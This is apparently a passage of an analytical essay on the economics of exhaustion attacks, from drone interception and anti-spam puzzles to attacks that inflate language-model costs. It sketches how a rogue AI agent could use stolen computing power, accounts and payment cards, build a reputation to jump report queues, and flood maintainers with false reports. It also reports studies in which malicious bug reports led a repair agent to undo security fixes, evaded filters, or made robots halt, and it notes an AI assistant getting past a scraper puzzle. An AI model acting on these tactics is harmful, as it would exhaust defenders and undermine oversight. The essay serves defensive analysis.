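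Russia's mass drone attacks on Ukraine are an exhaustion strategy. Starting in September 2024, Russia raised its launches from about 200 a week to more than 1,000, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, and accepted losses that often exceeded 75%. Ukraine kept pace but used up many of its expensive Western interceptors. The United States had the same problem in its 2026 war with Iran, when it sometimes fired missiles worth over $1 million at drones that cost $20,000 to $50,000 (Fortune, 2026).

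Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) reports that a Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million. A missile for the smaller NASAMS system costs slightly over $1 million. One Patriot costs about 86 times as much as the Shahed it is fired at, and if crews fire two to be sure of a hit, the ratio is 171. The price of the drone is uncertain, however. Phenomenal World (2026) cites estimates from $20,000 to $80,000, but the exchange is poor even at the top of that range, where two Patriots would cost 75 times as much as their target.

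### The move to cheap interceptors

In 2025 Ukraine began mass-producing small drones that ram attacking drones or explode beside them. These interceptors cost $3,000 to $5,000 each, and President Zelenskyy has claimed an average success rate of over 60%. The success rate per flight appears to be lower. According to the military, interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed just over 1,500 Russian drones, or one for every 4.2 sorties. Some interceptors may have returned unused, so probably no more than 4.2 were used up per kill.

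The table uses prices of $4,000 per interceptor drone and $35,000 per Shahed. It includes only the cost of the weapons, and the figure of two missiles per target is an assumption.

| Weapon | Shots per kill | Cost per kill | Ratio to a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2 | $6 million | 171 |
| NASAMS | 2 | $2 million | 57 |
| Interceptor drone, claimed success rate | 1.7 | $6,700 | 0.19 |
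| Interceptor drone, February 2026 | 4.2 | $16,800 | 0.48 |

Even on the less favourable figures, the ratio fell more than 300-fold. Guns can also be cheap. Germany paid an average of €560 a round for Gepard anti-aircraft gun ammunition, according to Delo.ua's *Реактивні "Шахеди" змінюють ціну захисту* (2026), so a kill that takes 20 rounds costs €11,200. Western forces are also testing guided rockets, whose guidance kits cost $15,000 to $20,000 (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS*, 2026).

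These prices leave out a large fixed cost. Federico Borsari, an analyst quoted in The Independent's *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful*, warns that interceptors depend on sensors, fast command and skilled operators. Ukraine's figures support him. Military Times reports that front-line units received over 1,500 interceptors a day in December and January, or about 45,000 a month, yet flew only 6,300 sorties in February. The two figures may not be comparable, but front-line units probably lacked crews and radar more than drones.

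Russia has adapted in two ways. About a third of the drones in its mass attacks are now foam and plywood decoys, meant to use up interceptors and confuse the defence. If a decoy costs $10,000 and destroying it costs $16,800, the defender is again spending more than the attacker. Russia also switched to jet-powered Shaheds, which leave less time to intercept them. It launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026), and Ukraine's overall success rate fell. In October Ukraine stopped 89% of conventional Shaheds but only 66% of the jets (UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026*, 2026). The two rates together imply that about 60% of the Shaheds were jets, so Russia had shifted mainly to the type that Ukraine stopped less often.

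Jet-powered Shaheds cost more to intercept. A follow-up article, Delo.ua's *Збиття реактивних "Шахедів" може обходитися Україні майже в $1 млрд на рік*, estimates that 32,000 interceptions in 2027 would take $640 million to $960 million in ammunition. That is $20,000 to $30,000 per interception, still less than the price of an ordinary Shahed.

### Damage and stock

The price of the interceptor is only part of *r*, which also includes the damage done by drones that get through. Suppose each of those drones does $500,000 of damage on average. The example below assumes that interceptor drones alone achieved Ukraine's October success rates, which actually cover all its defences.

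| Per attacking drone | Conventional | Jet-powered |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | $15,000 | $13,000 |
| Expected damage | $55,000 | $170,000 |
| Total (*r*) | $70,000 | $183,000 |
| Ratio to $35,000 | 2.0 | 5.2 |

The ratio is now above one in both cases, and the interceptors are the smaller part of the cost. Free interceptors would save only $13,000 per jet. In this example, raising the share of jets stopped to 77.4%, which Ukraine had reached by the last full week of November (UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*), would save $57,000 per jet. A defender with cheap interceptors should therefore be willing to spend considerably more on each one if that makes it more accurate. The jets probably cost Russia more than $35,000 each, which would lower their ratio.

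To decide whether to fire, the defender should compare the cost of the shot with the damage it is likely to prevent. Two Patriots at $6 million are a bad trade for a drone heading for an empty field and a good one for a drone about to destroy a $50 million transformer station. The drone's price affects whether Russia can afford to keep launching, but it is irrelevant to the decision to fire.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point raises a different objection to price ratios, which is that they leave out the attacks that never happen because air defence also keeps enemy bombers away. This is true, but it justifies owning Patriots rather than firing them at drones.

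A defender may also run out of missiles while it still has money. If it has a stock of *S* missiles, fires *u* a month and receives *q* a month, with *u* greater than *q*, the stock lasts:

*T* = *S*/(*u* − *q*)

Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones in the first ten months of 2026, or about 5,750 a month. If a defender fired two missiles at just 5% of them, it would use about 575 missiles a month. With an assumed stock of 1,000 and deliveries of 50 a month, it would run out in less than two months. Wealthy allies could conceivably pay for the missiles, at about $1.7 billion a month, but paying more would not make a factory deliver sooner. Every Patriot fired at a drone is also unavailable against a ballistic missile, which an interceptor drone can't stop. At the end of November, Ukraine was still waiting for interceptor missiles its partners had promised. *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way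 Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) makes the same point about defenders in general, whose magazines can empty faster than they refill.

### Rogue agents, with and without factories

A rogue agent that wanted to fight this way would also be limited by how fast it could produce drones. Defence24's *Race for the skies* (2026) puts Russian production at 5,800 drones a month, almost exactly the rate at which Russia launched them. An agent would need materials, a factory and people or robots to run it, and a defender could find and shut down all of these. The agent might buy or steal a few hundred drones, but sustaining a campaign like Russia's would be much harder.

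Digital attacks need only computing power and network access, and an attacker can steal both. The botnets behind the record floods had infected over three million devices. American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted four of them in March 2026, and Cloudflare suggests this may explain the fall in very large attacks between the second and third quarters. The timing doesn't fit very well, because such attacks rose from 130 in the first quarter to 805 in the second, just after the operation. New botnets have appeared since.

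Unlike ammunition, a filtering rule isn't used up, and it works as well on the billionth packet as on the first. But the low cost of stopping floods depends on the packets sharing a feature that a machine can spot without understanding them. Cloudflare's filter even coped with an attack that randomised many of the packets' features. A set of false vulnerability reports, each about a different function, may have no such pattern, so someone has to check whether each one is true, just as Ukraine's crews have to treat a convincing decoy as a real drone.

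The Patriot is the better comparison for that kind of attack, because maintainers' hours, like missiles, can run out long before the money does. A software defender can respond faster than Ukraine, which needed months to develop interceptors for jets. It can send a new filter to every server within seconds, but the attacker can change its software just as quickly.

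## Can the cost be pushed back onto the attacker?

The defences described so far lower *r*, the cost of answering an attack. The cost-exchange ratio, *r*/*a*, also falls when *a*, the cost of attacking, rises. Suppose a false vulnerability report costs ten cents to make and takes 1.5 hours, the lowest estimate for curl, to dismiss. At $150 an hour, the defender spends $225, so the ratio is 2,250. Raising the attacker's cost to $10 would lower the ratio to 22.5, as would cutting the defender's cost to $2.25. But measures that raise the attacker's cost usually make honest senders pay too.

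### Puzzles for email

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed making email senders spend computing time on each message instead of paying a fee. The sender's computer solves a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient, and the recipient's mail program discards any message without a valid, recent solution. In their example, solving a puzzle takes ten seconds and checking the answer takes a hundredth of a second. They also require that solving many puzzles together take no less time per puzzle than solving one, so that spammers can't save time by solving them in bulk. Each user keeps a list of frequent correspondents, whose mail gets through without a solution.

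Adam Back independently invented Hashcash in 1997. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without running the function. The sender combines the recipient's address and the time with an arbitrary value, and keeps changing that value until the hash starts with enough binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the sender's average work, but the recipient still needs only one hash to check the result.

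In 2004, Laurie and Clayton calculated in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* how hard such a puzzle would have to be to stop spam. They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each computer costs about $1 a day to run, and the spammer wants another $1 a day for labour. Advertisers of high-margin goods could afford to pay 0.1 cents per email, so the spammer needs to send 2,000 emails a day from each computer to bring in $2. Each puzzle has to take 43 seconds to keep a computer below that number.

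A spammer who steals computers doesn't have to cover their cost, so Laurie and Clayton looked instead at how many messages those computers could send. They assumed a million hijacked machines, roughly the number one virus had infected that January. Keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. Owners would also find it hard to notice their machines solving puzzles in the background.

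| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer steals a million |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Computing time for 60 honest emails, the daily average per machine | 43 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| Honest customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The last two rows come from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The hourly limit catches more of these customers because people often switch on a computer, send a batch of messages and switch it off, while a spammer's machines run all day. According to CircleID, Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable.

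Back objected that senders could be required to solve a puzzle only when writing to someone for the first time. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the numbers but said it would add many complications. If one honest email in twenty went to a new contact, 60 emails would take 17 minutes of computing instead of 5.8 hours. But an attacker who hijacks a computer usually gets its owner's address book too, and could email everyone in it without solving a puzzle.

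### Puzzles against AI scrapers

Puzzles have come back since 2025 as a defence against programs that copy websites to collect data for AI. The best-known tool, Anubis, makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before it can open a page. By default, the puzzle takes about 65,000 hashes, and solving it gives the visitor access for a week.

In *Anubis*, Ormandy estimated in August 2025 how much computing a scraper would need to solve these puzzles. Using the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a guess at the number of sites running it, he found that a free virtual machine could solve the puzzles for all of them in about six minutes. Each solution earns a week-long pass, so a scraper does less work per page as it requests more pages, the kind of saving that Dwork and Naor wanted to rule out.

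The calculation assumes that a scraper needs one pass per site, but many scrapers spread their requests over many addresses. LWN, a news site about Linux, saw traffic from millions of addresses, none of which made more than two or three requests a week. A forum user called Symbiote reported over a million requests from more than 500,000 addresses, and someone replied that such a scraper would need 500,000 passes. At Ormandy's speed, computing those passes would take about 4.3 hours for one site. If a processor costs five cents an hour, the scraper's operator would pay about 22 cents for a million pages, or nothing if the machines were stolen.

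Anubis did work for a while, but mostly because the most common scrapers couldn't run the JavaScript needed to solve the puzzle. Its developer describes this limitation in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* and says that Anubis lets through any scraper that can run the JavaScript. Scrappey, a web-scraping company, says that Anubis blocked most scraping at the code host Codeberg for several months before many scrapers learned to solve the puzzles in August 2025. Learning to get past them is now easy. When Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, asked an AI assistant to read a page protected by Anubis, the assistant wrote its own program to get past the puzzle.

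Zakaria estimates that such a program needs about 1.3 milliseconds per puzzle, while a person waits one to five seconds for the page. At ten million puzzles a day and two seconds each, people would spend a combined total of about 230 years waiting every year. Text browsers and screen readers that don't run JavaScript can't get past the puzzle. Anubis's documentation recommends combining puzzles with stronger checks, according to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026).

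*NGCaptcha* (2025), which describes a similar system, argues more optimistically that even half a second per puzzle is a considerable burden over a large campaign. But a million half-second puzzles take only 139 processor-hours, or about $7 at the same price.

A commenter in a discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis* explained that puzzles make sense against password guessing, because an attacker makes millions of wrong guesses for each right one and even a little work per guess adds up. A scraper, however, gains something from every page. An agent trying to exhaust a defender is in the same position as the scraper, because every false report uses up some of the defender's time. The puzzle therefore has to cost the attacker nearly as much as the response costs the defender.

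The cost can be pushed back onto the attacker when a machine responds. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes client puzzles, in which a server sets aside memory and processing for a connection only after the visitor solves a puzzle. If the connection costs the server a hundredth of a cent, the puzzle needs to cost the visitor no more than that. But a false report to curl costs $225 in human time, and a puzzle that matched that cost would take 4,500 processor-hours, or about six months on a single processor.

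### Refundable deposits

A deposit can be large without costing a good sender much, because the sender gets it back if the message proves worthwhile. The idea has long existed in email. Under IronPort's Bonded Sender programme, bulk mailers put up money that they could lose if recipients complained. An ordinary fee would be far more expensive for honest senders. In a 2004 slide presentation, Laurie and Clayton estimated that charging one cent per email would cost $91 billion a year. A deposit system would return most of that money.

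If the defender keeps the deposit *d* on a false report, its net cost falls to *r* − *d* and the attacker's rises to *a* + *d*. The ratio becomes:

(*r* − *d*)/(*a* + *d*)

The ratio reaches one when *d* is half the difference between *r* and *a*. In the curl example, that is a deposit of about $112. The team still loses the time, though. A hundred false reports would bring in $11,200 but take at least 150 hours to read.

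Honest reporters lose money when the project judges their reports harshly. If curl had refunded deposits only for confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026, about 85% of reporters would have lost theirs, at an average cost of $95 per report. If it had also refunded deposits for ordinary bugs, about 42% would have lost theirs, at an average cost of $47 per report. A project could refund the deposit for every report that seemed to be in good faith, but an AI agent can write false reports that also seem to be in good faith. The project also has a financial reason to reject reports, unless the forfeited deposits go to someone else.

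There is little published evidence on how well deposits work for vulnerability reports. Stenberg considered a refundable fee in July 2025 but thought it rather hostile for an open project to ask for one, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system to handle the payments. A $112 deposit is also a serious obstacle for a student or for a researcher in a poor country, even if it is sure to be refunded.

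### Evidence from the sender

A defender can require senders to do work it would otherwise do itself, instead of charging them money. GitHub, which was receiving a growing number of weak vulnerability reports, announced in May 2026 that it would consider a report complete only if it included a working proof of concept that demonstrated real harm. Researchers may use AI but must check its output before submitting it. Help Net Security reports that Linus Torvalds wants people who find Linux bugs with AI to write a patch as well.

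The sender has to search for an input that triggers the flaw, while the recipient only has to run it. If the run takes two minutes at five cents an hour, rejecting a demonstration that doesn't work costs less than a fifth of a cent. Requiring a working demonstration takes up honest researchers' time and excludes some real flaws. In the smart-contract tests described earlier, an automated tool failed to produce a working exploit for 18% of the real flaws.

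Demonstrating that something happens doesn't show that it matters. GitHub receives many accurate reports of harm that occurs only after a user has chosen to run untrusted code. It rejects them because it considers that choice the user's responsibility, but someone first has to work out that each report is of this kind.

### Code that comes with a proof

A proof of concept can show that a program is unsafe. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula described a way for a sender to show that a program is safe. It is for recipients who have to run code written by strangers:

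1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read and write only the memory assigned to it.
2. The sender writes the program and a mathematical proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software works out from the program itself which statement the proof has to establish.
4. A small checker goes through the proof one step at a time, and the recipient runs the program only if every step is valid.

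Each step of a proof follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof mechanically, however long the sender took to find it. If an attacker changes the program in transit, the proof either fails the check or still shows that the changed program is safe. Necula and Peter Lee had tried this in 1996 with small programs that sort network traffic. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds, after which the program ran at full speed with no further safety checks.

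Rice's theorem still applies, but the burden now falls on the sender, because the recipient rejects even a safe program if its author can't find a proof. This burden is considerable for honest programmers. Compilers can produce simple memory-safety proofs automatically, but deeper proofs can take years, as seL4's did. AI may reduce that work for attackers as well as honest senders, which does no harm here because a proof of safety holds no matter who sends the program.

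As with seL4's specification, the proof covers only what the policy states. A policy can limit which memory a program uses, which functions it calls and how many steps it takes, but it can't easily rule out harmful combinations of permitted steps. A proof about code also can't establish that an intrusion alert is real or that a bug is serious. Proof-carrying code could therefore help with patches and plug-ins, but not with most of the reports that take up a maintainer's time.

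### Limits on each identity

GitHub tightened its rules again in July 2026. Researchers whose HackerOne record falls below a threshold can now make only a limited number of submissions, up to four at the start (GitHub, 2026). Those with a good record can join an invitation-only programme with faster answers and higher rewards, such as $20,000 instead of $5,000 for a high-severity flaw. This partly addresses a complaint from experienced researchers. In May, Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security company Assetnote, had told Help Net Security that companies were taking far longer to review legitimate reports and couldn't tell him from someone with no credibility.

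An attacker can get around the limit of four reports by opening new accounts, so the limit's strength depends on what an account costs. If a new account costs *i* and allows *L* reports, the limit adds *i*/*L* to the cost of each report. With a limit of four, a $2 account adds 50 cents per report. Adding $225 would require a $900 account, and honest newcomers would have to pay that price too.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) found that when anyone can start again under a new name for free, a community can do little better than distrust all newcomers until they have built up a record. Similarly, according to CircleID, Jean Camp and Debin Liu wanted to combine email puzzles with a reputation for each machine, because they had noted that a computer sending mail for the first time was over 95% likely to be sending spam. Up to one in twenty first-time senders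 would then face suspicion despite being legitimate.

On the web, an internet address is often the nearest thing to an identity, and it costs very little. Residential proxy networks sell access to the addresses of ordinary homes. Google took down one such network, IPIDEA, in January 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) says this affected millions of consumer devices. A limit of ten pages a day per address would not catch a scraper that loads only three pages a week from each one.

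Cryptographic signatures are harder to fake. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, AI agents can sign their requests so that a site knows whose agent sent them. But *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that signing is voluntary and that several agents, including Perplexity's Comet, don't do it. A site could refuse all unsigned requests, but that would also block every person whose browser doesn't sign.

### What a rogue agent would actually pay

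A rogue agent might have stolen computing power, stolen accounts or many copies of itself. Each affects these costs differently.

| | Stolen computing power | Stolen accounts | Many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Costs no money, but limits attempts per day | Free if known senders are exempt | Full price for each attempt |
| Deposit | Full price | Free if the account can pay | Full price for each report |
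| Working proof of concept | Costs machine time | Full price | Full price, but the work goes faster |
| Limit per identity | Free if hijacked home devices supply the addresses | Free until someone notices | One identity per copy |

Copying itself gives the agent more workers, but no more money, hardware or accounts. Stealing hardware helps it more, although puzzles still limit what it can do with that hardware. If the agent has *M* processors and each puzzle takes *t* seconds, it can make 86,400*M*/*t* attempts a day. In the earlier example, 9,600 attempts a day were enough to overload four analysts. To hold the agent to that number, each puzzle would have to take two and a half hours if it had stolen 1,000 processors, and 104 days if it had stolen a million. Someone reporting a serious flaw might accept a wait of two and a half hours, but nobody would wait that long to log in.

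Accounts with a good record are valuable to steal because they get around several of these measures at once. An agent could also build a good record itself. Seven accepted low-severity findings are enough to qualify for GitHub's invitation-only programme, and GitHub would pay the agent $1,750 for them. After that, its reports would get faster attention than a newcomer's.

The agent could cover deposits with a stolen bank card for a while, but when the card's owner disputes the payments, the defender may have to return the money after doing the work. If the agent uses money it has earned, or stolen money that can't be recovered, each deposit it loses pays for some of the defence.

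Proof-of-concept rules are harder to get around with stolen accounts, because the demonstration has to work whoever sends it. An agent meant to waste time would look for the cheapest flaw that still takes a person a while to judge. If finding and demonstrating a trivial bug costs $3 and assessing it costs $225, the ratio is 75, which is far better than 2,250 but still ruinous for a small project. Adding a $110 deposit would bring the ratio down to about one, but only if the project kept the deposit when a bug was real but harmless. About 43% of curl's reports in 2026 described such bugs, and most of them probably came from people trying to help, who would lose their deposits under this rule.

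## What if the attacker targets the defensive services themselves?

The calculations so far mostly assume that a service spends about the same amount on every case. An agent can raise *r* without sending more inputs by finding ones that need far more work than usual. It can also overload a service to slip a real attack past it. Attackers used both methods before language models existed.

### Inputs that trigger the slowest case

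Many programs use methods that are fast on ordinary input but extremely slow on rare input. Programmers accept this because the slow case almost never happens by chance. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, showed that an attacker can trigger it on purpose. Their main example is the hash table, which stores items in numbered buckets. A formula turns each item's name into a bucket number, so the program searches only one bucket. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program must search them all each time it adds another, and doubling the number of items quadruples the total work.

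The formulas were public, so an attacker could work out a list of colliding names in advance. About an hour of computing produced such lists for two versions of the programming language Perl. One version took 6,506 seconds to load about 90,000 names chosen to collide in it, but less than two seconds to load a list designed for the other version. An attacker can reuse the same list against every program that stores outsiders' input in the same kind of table.

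Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, an intrusion detector (a program that monitors network traffic for signs of an attack). The attack cut Bro's speed from 1,200 packets per second to 24. Attack traffic of 16 kilobits per second, less than a dial-up modem can send, made Bro miss 71% of its incoming traffic. Bro was running on a slow machine that a plain flood of 400 kilobits per second could have overwhelmed, so the attack reduced the bandwidth needed by a factor of 25.

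*Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (Smith, Estan and Jha, 2006) reports a much larger slowdown in Snort, another intrusion detector. A Snort rule looks for several pieces of text in a packet. When one is missing, Snort goes back and tries other matches for the earlier ones. An attacker can put so many partial matches in a packet that Snort repeats some checks hundreds of millions of times. For the worst rule measured, inspection was 1.5 million times slower than for average traffic.

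They then tested whether this could hide a real attack. Snort normally detected all 300 of their test intrusions. When they also sent one hostile packet every three seconds, which used only 4 kilobits per second, it detected none. The only signs of trouble were heavy processor use and an occasional port-scan warning.

Changing the software is a better response to a slowdown of this size than buying more computers. Smith and colleagues had Snort record failed checks so that it never repeated one at the same place. With some further optimisations, this kept the slowdown below tenfold and used less than 0.1% more memory, and Snort again detected all 300 intrusions. For hash tables, Crosby and Wallach recommended a formula with a secret random key that the program chooses when it starts, so nobody can prepare colliding names in advance. In a test with realistic memory use, their version processed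 33 megabytes per second, compared with 50 for the simplest unsafe formula.

Both repairs are amortized defences, and much better than making every visitor solve a puzzle. Crosby and Wallach thought puzzles might be reasonable for operations that inherently need a lot of computation, but not where the only problem is a poor algorithm. Language models are harder to repair this way because some legitimate questions need a lot of computation.

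### Making a language model work longer

The cost of running a language model depends heavily on how many tokens it writes, and the input affects that number. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that exploit this. Early ones, called sponge examples (2021), increased the cost of running language models about thirtyfold. One raised a translation system's response time from a millisecond to six seconds.

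Newer models reason at length before they answer, and agents also call outside tools, so attackers have more ways to raise the cost of a request. *OverThink* (2025) describes inputs that raise the cost of reasoning, both in models used alone and in agents. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) focuses more on the provider, which pays for the computing. Its prompts led models to produce about 18,800 tokens on average, six to seven times as many as ordinary prompts did. The table gives the largest increases that Gu and colleagues list for several kinds of attack.

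| Target | Largest reported increase |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before an answer | 100 times the tokens |
| An agent's tool calls | 658 times the cost per query |
| A model that screens inputs for danger | 63 times the tokens, 148 times the delay |
| A chain of several models | 2,407 times the computing, 419 times the delay |

These are the attackers' best results, measured in different units, and most of the studies don't report what each attempt cost to make. The results also depend on the limits the operator sets. If a service normally writes 500 tokens and must stop at 32,000, no input can make it write more than 64 times its usual amount. Bounded services therefore have an advantage over open-ended agents against these attacks.

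The screening models in the third row are themselves defensive services. Several agents often share one model, so a single hostile document can delay all of those agents.

Such inputs are hard to recognise in advance. *ReasoningBomb*'s prompts got past the three detection methods tested between 98.4% and 99.8% of the time. Checking the results afterwards may not help, since the attacks on reasoning and tool calls can leave the final answer correct. A hard limit on computing works even when the attack isn't recognised, which is why Gu and colleagues consider it the most direct defence. Asking the model to be brief is much weaker, because the model may not follow the instruction.

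### A bug report for three hundredths of a cent

Attackers can make an automated repair service do a lot of work with little effort, even without prolonging any single case. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, tested this on copies of five well-known Python projects. They used a small open model to write 51 plausible but malicious bug reports and gave them to SWE-agent, a repair agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent wrote a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted. For example, 14 of the reports complained about an earlier security fix, and the agent undid the fix in 13 of those cases.

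A report cost about $0.000295 to write and an average of $0.87 to process. The researchers also tried several filters that read each report before the agent did. The best was a prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini, which cost $0.00268 per report and caught 24 of the 51. The table shows the ratio with no filter, with the o4-mini filter, and with an imaginary perfect filter at the same price.

| Filter | Machine cost per malicious report | Ratio to attack cost |
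|---|---|---|
| None | $0.87 | 2,900 |
| Best one tested, catches 47% | $0.46 | 1,600 |
| Perfect, same price | $0.0027 | 9 |

An attacker with $1,000 could send about 3.4 million reports. Answering them would cost $2.9 million without a filter, $1.6 million with the best one tested and about $9,100 with a perfect one. The price of the best filter hardly matters at present, because the reports it misses account for more than 99% of the cost. To bring the defender's cost down to 100 times the attacker's, a filter at this price would have to catch about 97% of the reports.

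The tested filter did even worse on the reports that matter most for exhaustion. Thirteen of the 51 were meant only to waste computing and reviewers' time, and the filter caught two of them. If the agent spends $0.87 on each of the other 11, the ratio is about 2,500. Thirteen is a small sample, but it makes sense that a filter that checks for malicious intent would miss a request for pointless tidying.

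These figures leave out human work. If a maintainer spends two minutes on each patch, at $150 an hour, *r* rises from $0.87 to $5.87 and the ratio without a filter rises to about 20,000. The filter wrongly flagged three of 100 genuine reports from one project. The tests began in May 2025. Newer models may be better at rejecting false reports, but they can also write more convincing ones.

### Budgets for each case and each day

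Przymus and colleagues limited their agent to $2 per report. An attack that prolonged its work could therefore raise the average cost from $0.87 to at most $2. Without the limit, an attack as effective as the strongest one on tool calls would raise the average to about $570.

Some honest reports need more than a hard budget allows. Costs in the study had a standard deviation of $0.39. If the costs of honest reports are similar to those in the study and follow a bell curve, a $2 limit would cut off very few of them, but a $1 limit would cut off more than a third. A limit would most often cut off reports of difficult bugs, some of which are serious.

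A limit also has to cover all the work a service does. Gu and colleagues discuss object detectors that cap how many objects they report but apply the cap only after comparing all the candidates, so the cap shortens the output without reducing the detector's work. In a different system that tracks objects through video, one stage stayed within its limit, but an earlier stage with no limit took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking. A triage service therefore needs a single budget for each case that covers every tool and model it calls.

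Early exit saves computation by stopping as soon as the service's confidence in an answer is high enough, so easy cases use only a fraction of the full amount. But an attacker can write inputs that keep confidence low, and one attack removed 90 to 100% of the savings. In another experiment, retraining restored nearly all the early exits but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 8 to 18 percentage points. A defender should therefore expect early exit to save computation on ordinary days, but still have enough capacity to run without it.

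Similarly, caching lowers the cost of reading source code more than the cost of judging a report. A triage service rereads much of the same code for every report, and providers charge less for text they have already processed, but the service must still reason about each new claim.

None of these measures limits the number of cases. If a project allows its repair agent $870 a day, about 1,000 malicious reports will use up the money, and they cost 30 cents to write.

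### Queues and shared computers

An attacker can overload a cascade without sending any extra requests. Gu and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small model answered the cases it was sure about and passed the rest to a larger model. Slightly altered images made the small model unsure, and the share it passed on rose from 46.3% to 99.9%. The larger model was already close to capacity, so although its workload only about doubled, delays grew much faster, as the queue model predicts. In a simulation, the time within which the system answered 99% of honest requests became about ten times as long.

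Keeping slightly more than twice the hardware the defender normally needs would solve this problem, but spare capacity would not be a sensible answer to an attack that multiplies the work by 60. Being ready for the longest request every time can also cut the number of requests that the same hardware handles at once to between a quarter and an eighth of what it would otherwise be. A provider can recover much of that lost capacity by estimating each request's length and sending short and long requests to separate groups of machines.

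The defender can also give known clients priority and limit how much of the larger model's time everyone else gets. In the same study, such a limit cut the 99th-percentile response time from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the larger model then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from unknown clients, up from 2.8%. The small model answered those alone, and overall accuracy on legitimate requests fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. An attacker with stolen accounts would get the same priority as known clients.

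### Relying on someone else's model

Most defenders rent their models, so a provider's decisions affect their costs and whether they can respond at all. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few leading providers for price, access or the ability to audit what a model does. At the rates listed in their paper, Anthropic charges five times as much per token for Opus 4.6 as for Haiku 4.5. If a defender lost access to Haiku and had to use Opus instead, the machine part of its *r* could rise fivefold.

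A model provider may also refuse particular requests. A triage service regularly sends exploit code to its model, and providers' safety filters are designed to detect that kind of material. An attacker could write reports that these filters are likely to reject, so that people would have to handle them. No study cited here has tested this, but it would take an attacker very little effort to try.

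*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that American companies made over 52% of the models used in May 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, and Chinese companies made over 35%. These figures leave out everyone who buys directly from a provider, but they suggest that a new rule in either country could affect a large share of defenders at once.

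The remedy is to keep a second model ready, preferably one the defender can run on its own machines. Happe and colleagues cite recent research in which small models did about as well as leading ones at breaking into systems, so a local model might be good enough for some defensive tasks. The defender has to buy or reserve hardware for it and test every service on both models. An untested backup is risky because an attacker may be able to choose when the defender has to switch to it.

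### One flaw in every copy

Copies of a service share its weaknesses. About 8% of Snort's more than 3,800 rules were vulnerable to the slowdown to some degree, and Smith and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of networks used Snort. An attacker could use the same packet against all of them. A rogue agent would gain even more from a flaw in a triage service that thousands of software projects shared to save money.

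Sharing also reduces the work of repair. Snort's developers added the caching fix to the program, and every network that installed the update received it. The danger is greatest before the fix is available, when nobody has a working copy to use instead.

Using different models helps somewhat. Gu and colleagues report an attack that made answers about 2 to 13 times longer when the attacker could study the model's internals, but only 1.5 to 2.5 times longer when the attacker reused the same prompts on another model. Using a different model doesn't guarantee protection, though, because the attack on tool calls worked on all six models tested.

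The models also have to make different mistakes. In the bug-report study, o4-mini caught everything that another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, caught, so adding GPT-4.1-mini to it would not have caught any more reports. All the filters together caught 32 of the 51 reports instead of 24. But a defender that blocks whatever any filter flags also gets every filter's false alarms, and GPT-4.1-mini alone flagged 34 of 100 genuine reports when it answered in plain text.

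Where possible, giving each copy its own random secret is cheaper than running several models. Crosby and Wallach's hash tables do this, so names that collide in one copy are unlikely to collide in another, even though all the copies use the same program. Language models have no equally reliable equivalent, since an input that prolongs one copy's reasoning will probably prolong the others' too.

### False alarms that shut things down

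Some services can respond to an attack by disconnecting a server, locking an account or stopping a machine. An attacker who can trigger that response can use the defence to do the damage. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on robots that obey spoken instructions, in which short phrases that sounded like safety concerns made the robots halt in up to 98.3% of attempts. The attack did not need to bypass the robots' safety training, because that training taught them to halt.

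Suppose a service takes a company's payment system offline for an hour whenever it raises an intrusion alarm. If that hour costs $50,000 and prevents $1 million of damage when the intrusion is real, disconnecting is worthwhile only if at least one alarm in twenty is real. In the earlier example, with one attack in 10,000 events, fewer than one alarm in a hundred was real. An attacker who learns to fake an alarm for $10 can make the company lose $50,000, which is 5,000 times what the attacker spent.

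The company could require a second, independent sign of an intrusion before it disconnects anything, but this gives a real intruder more time. Or it could limit the response to the affected account, which costs much less when the alarm is false but may not contain an intruder who has already moved beyond that account. Automatically restarting an overloaded detector also gives an intruder an opportunity, because the network is unmonitored during each restart.

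### When the budget runs out

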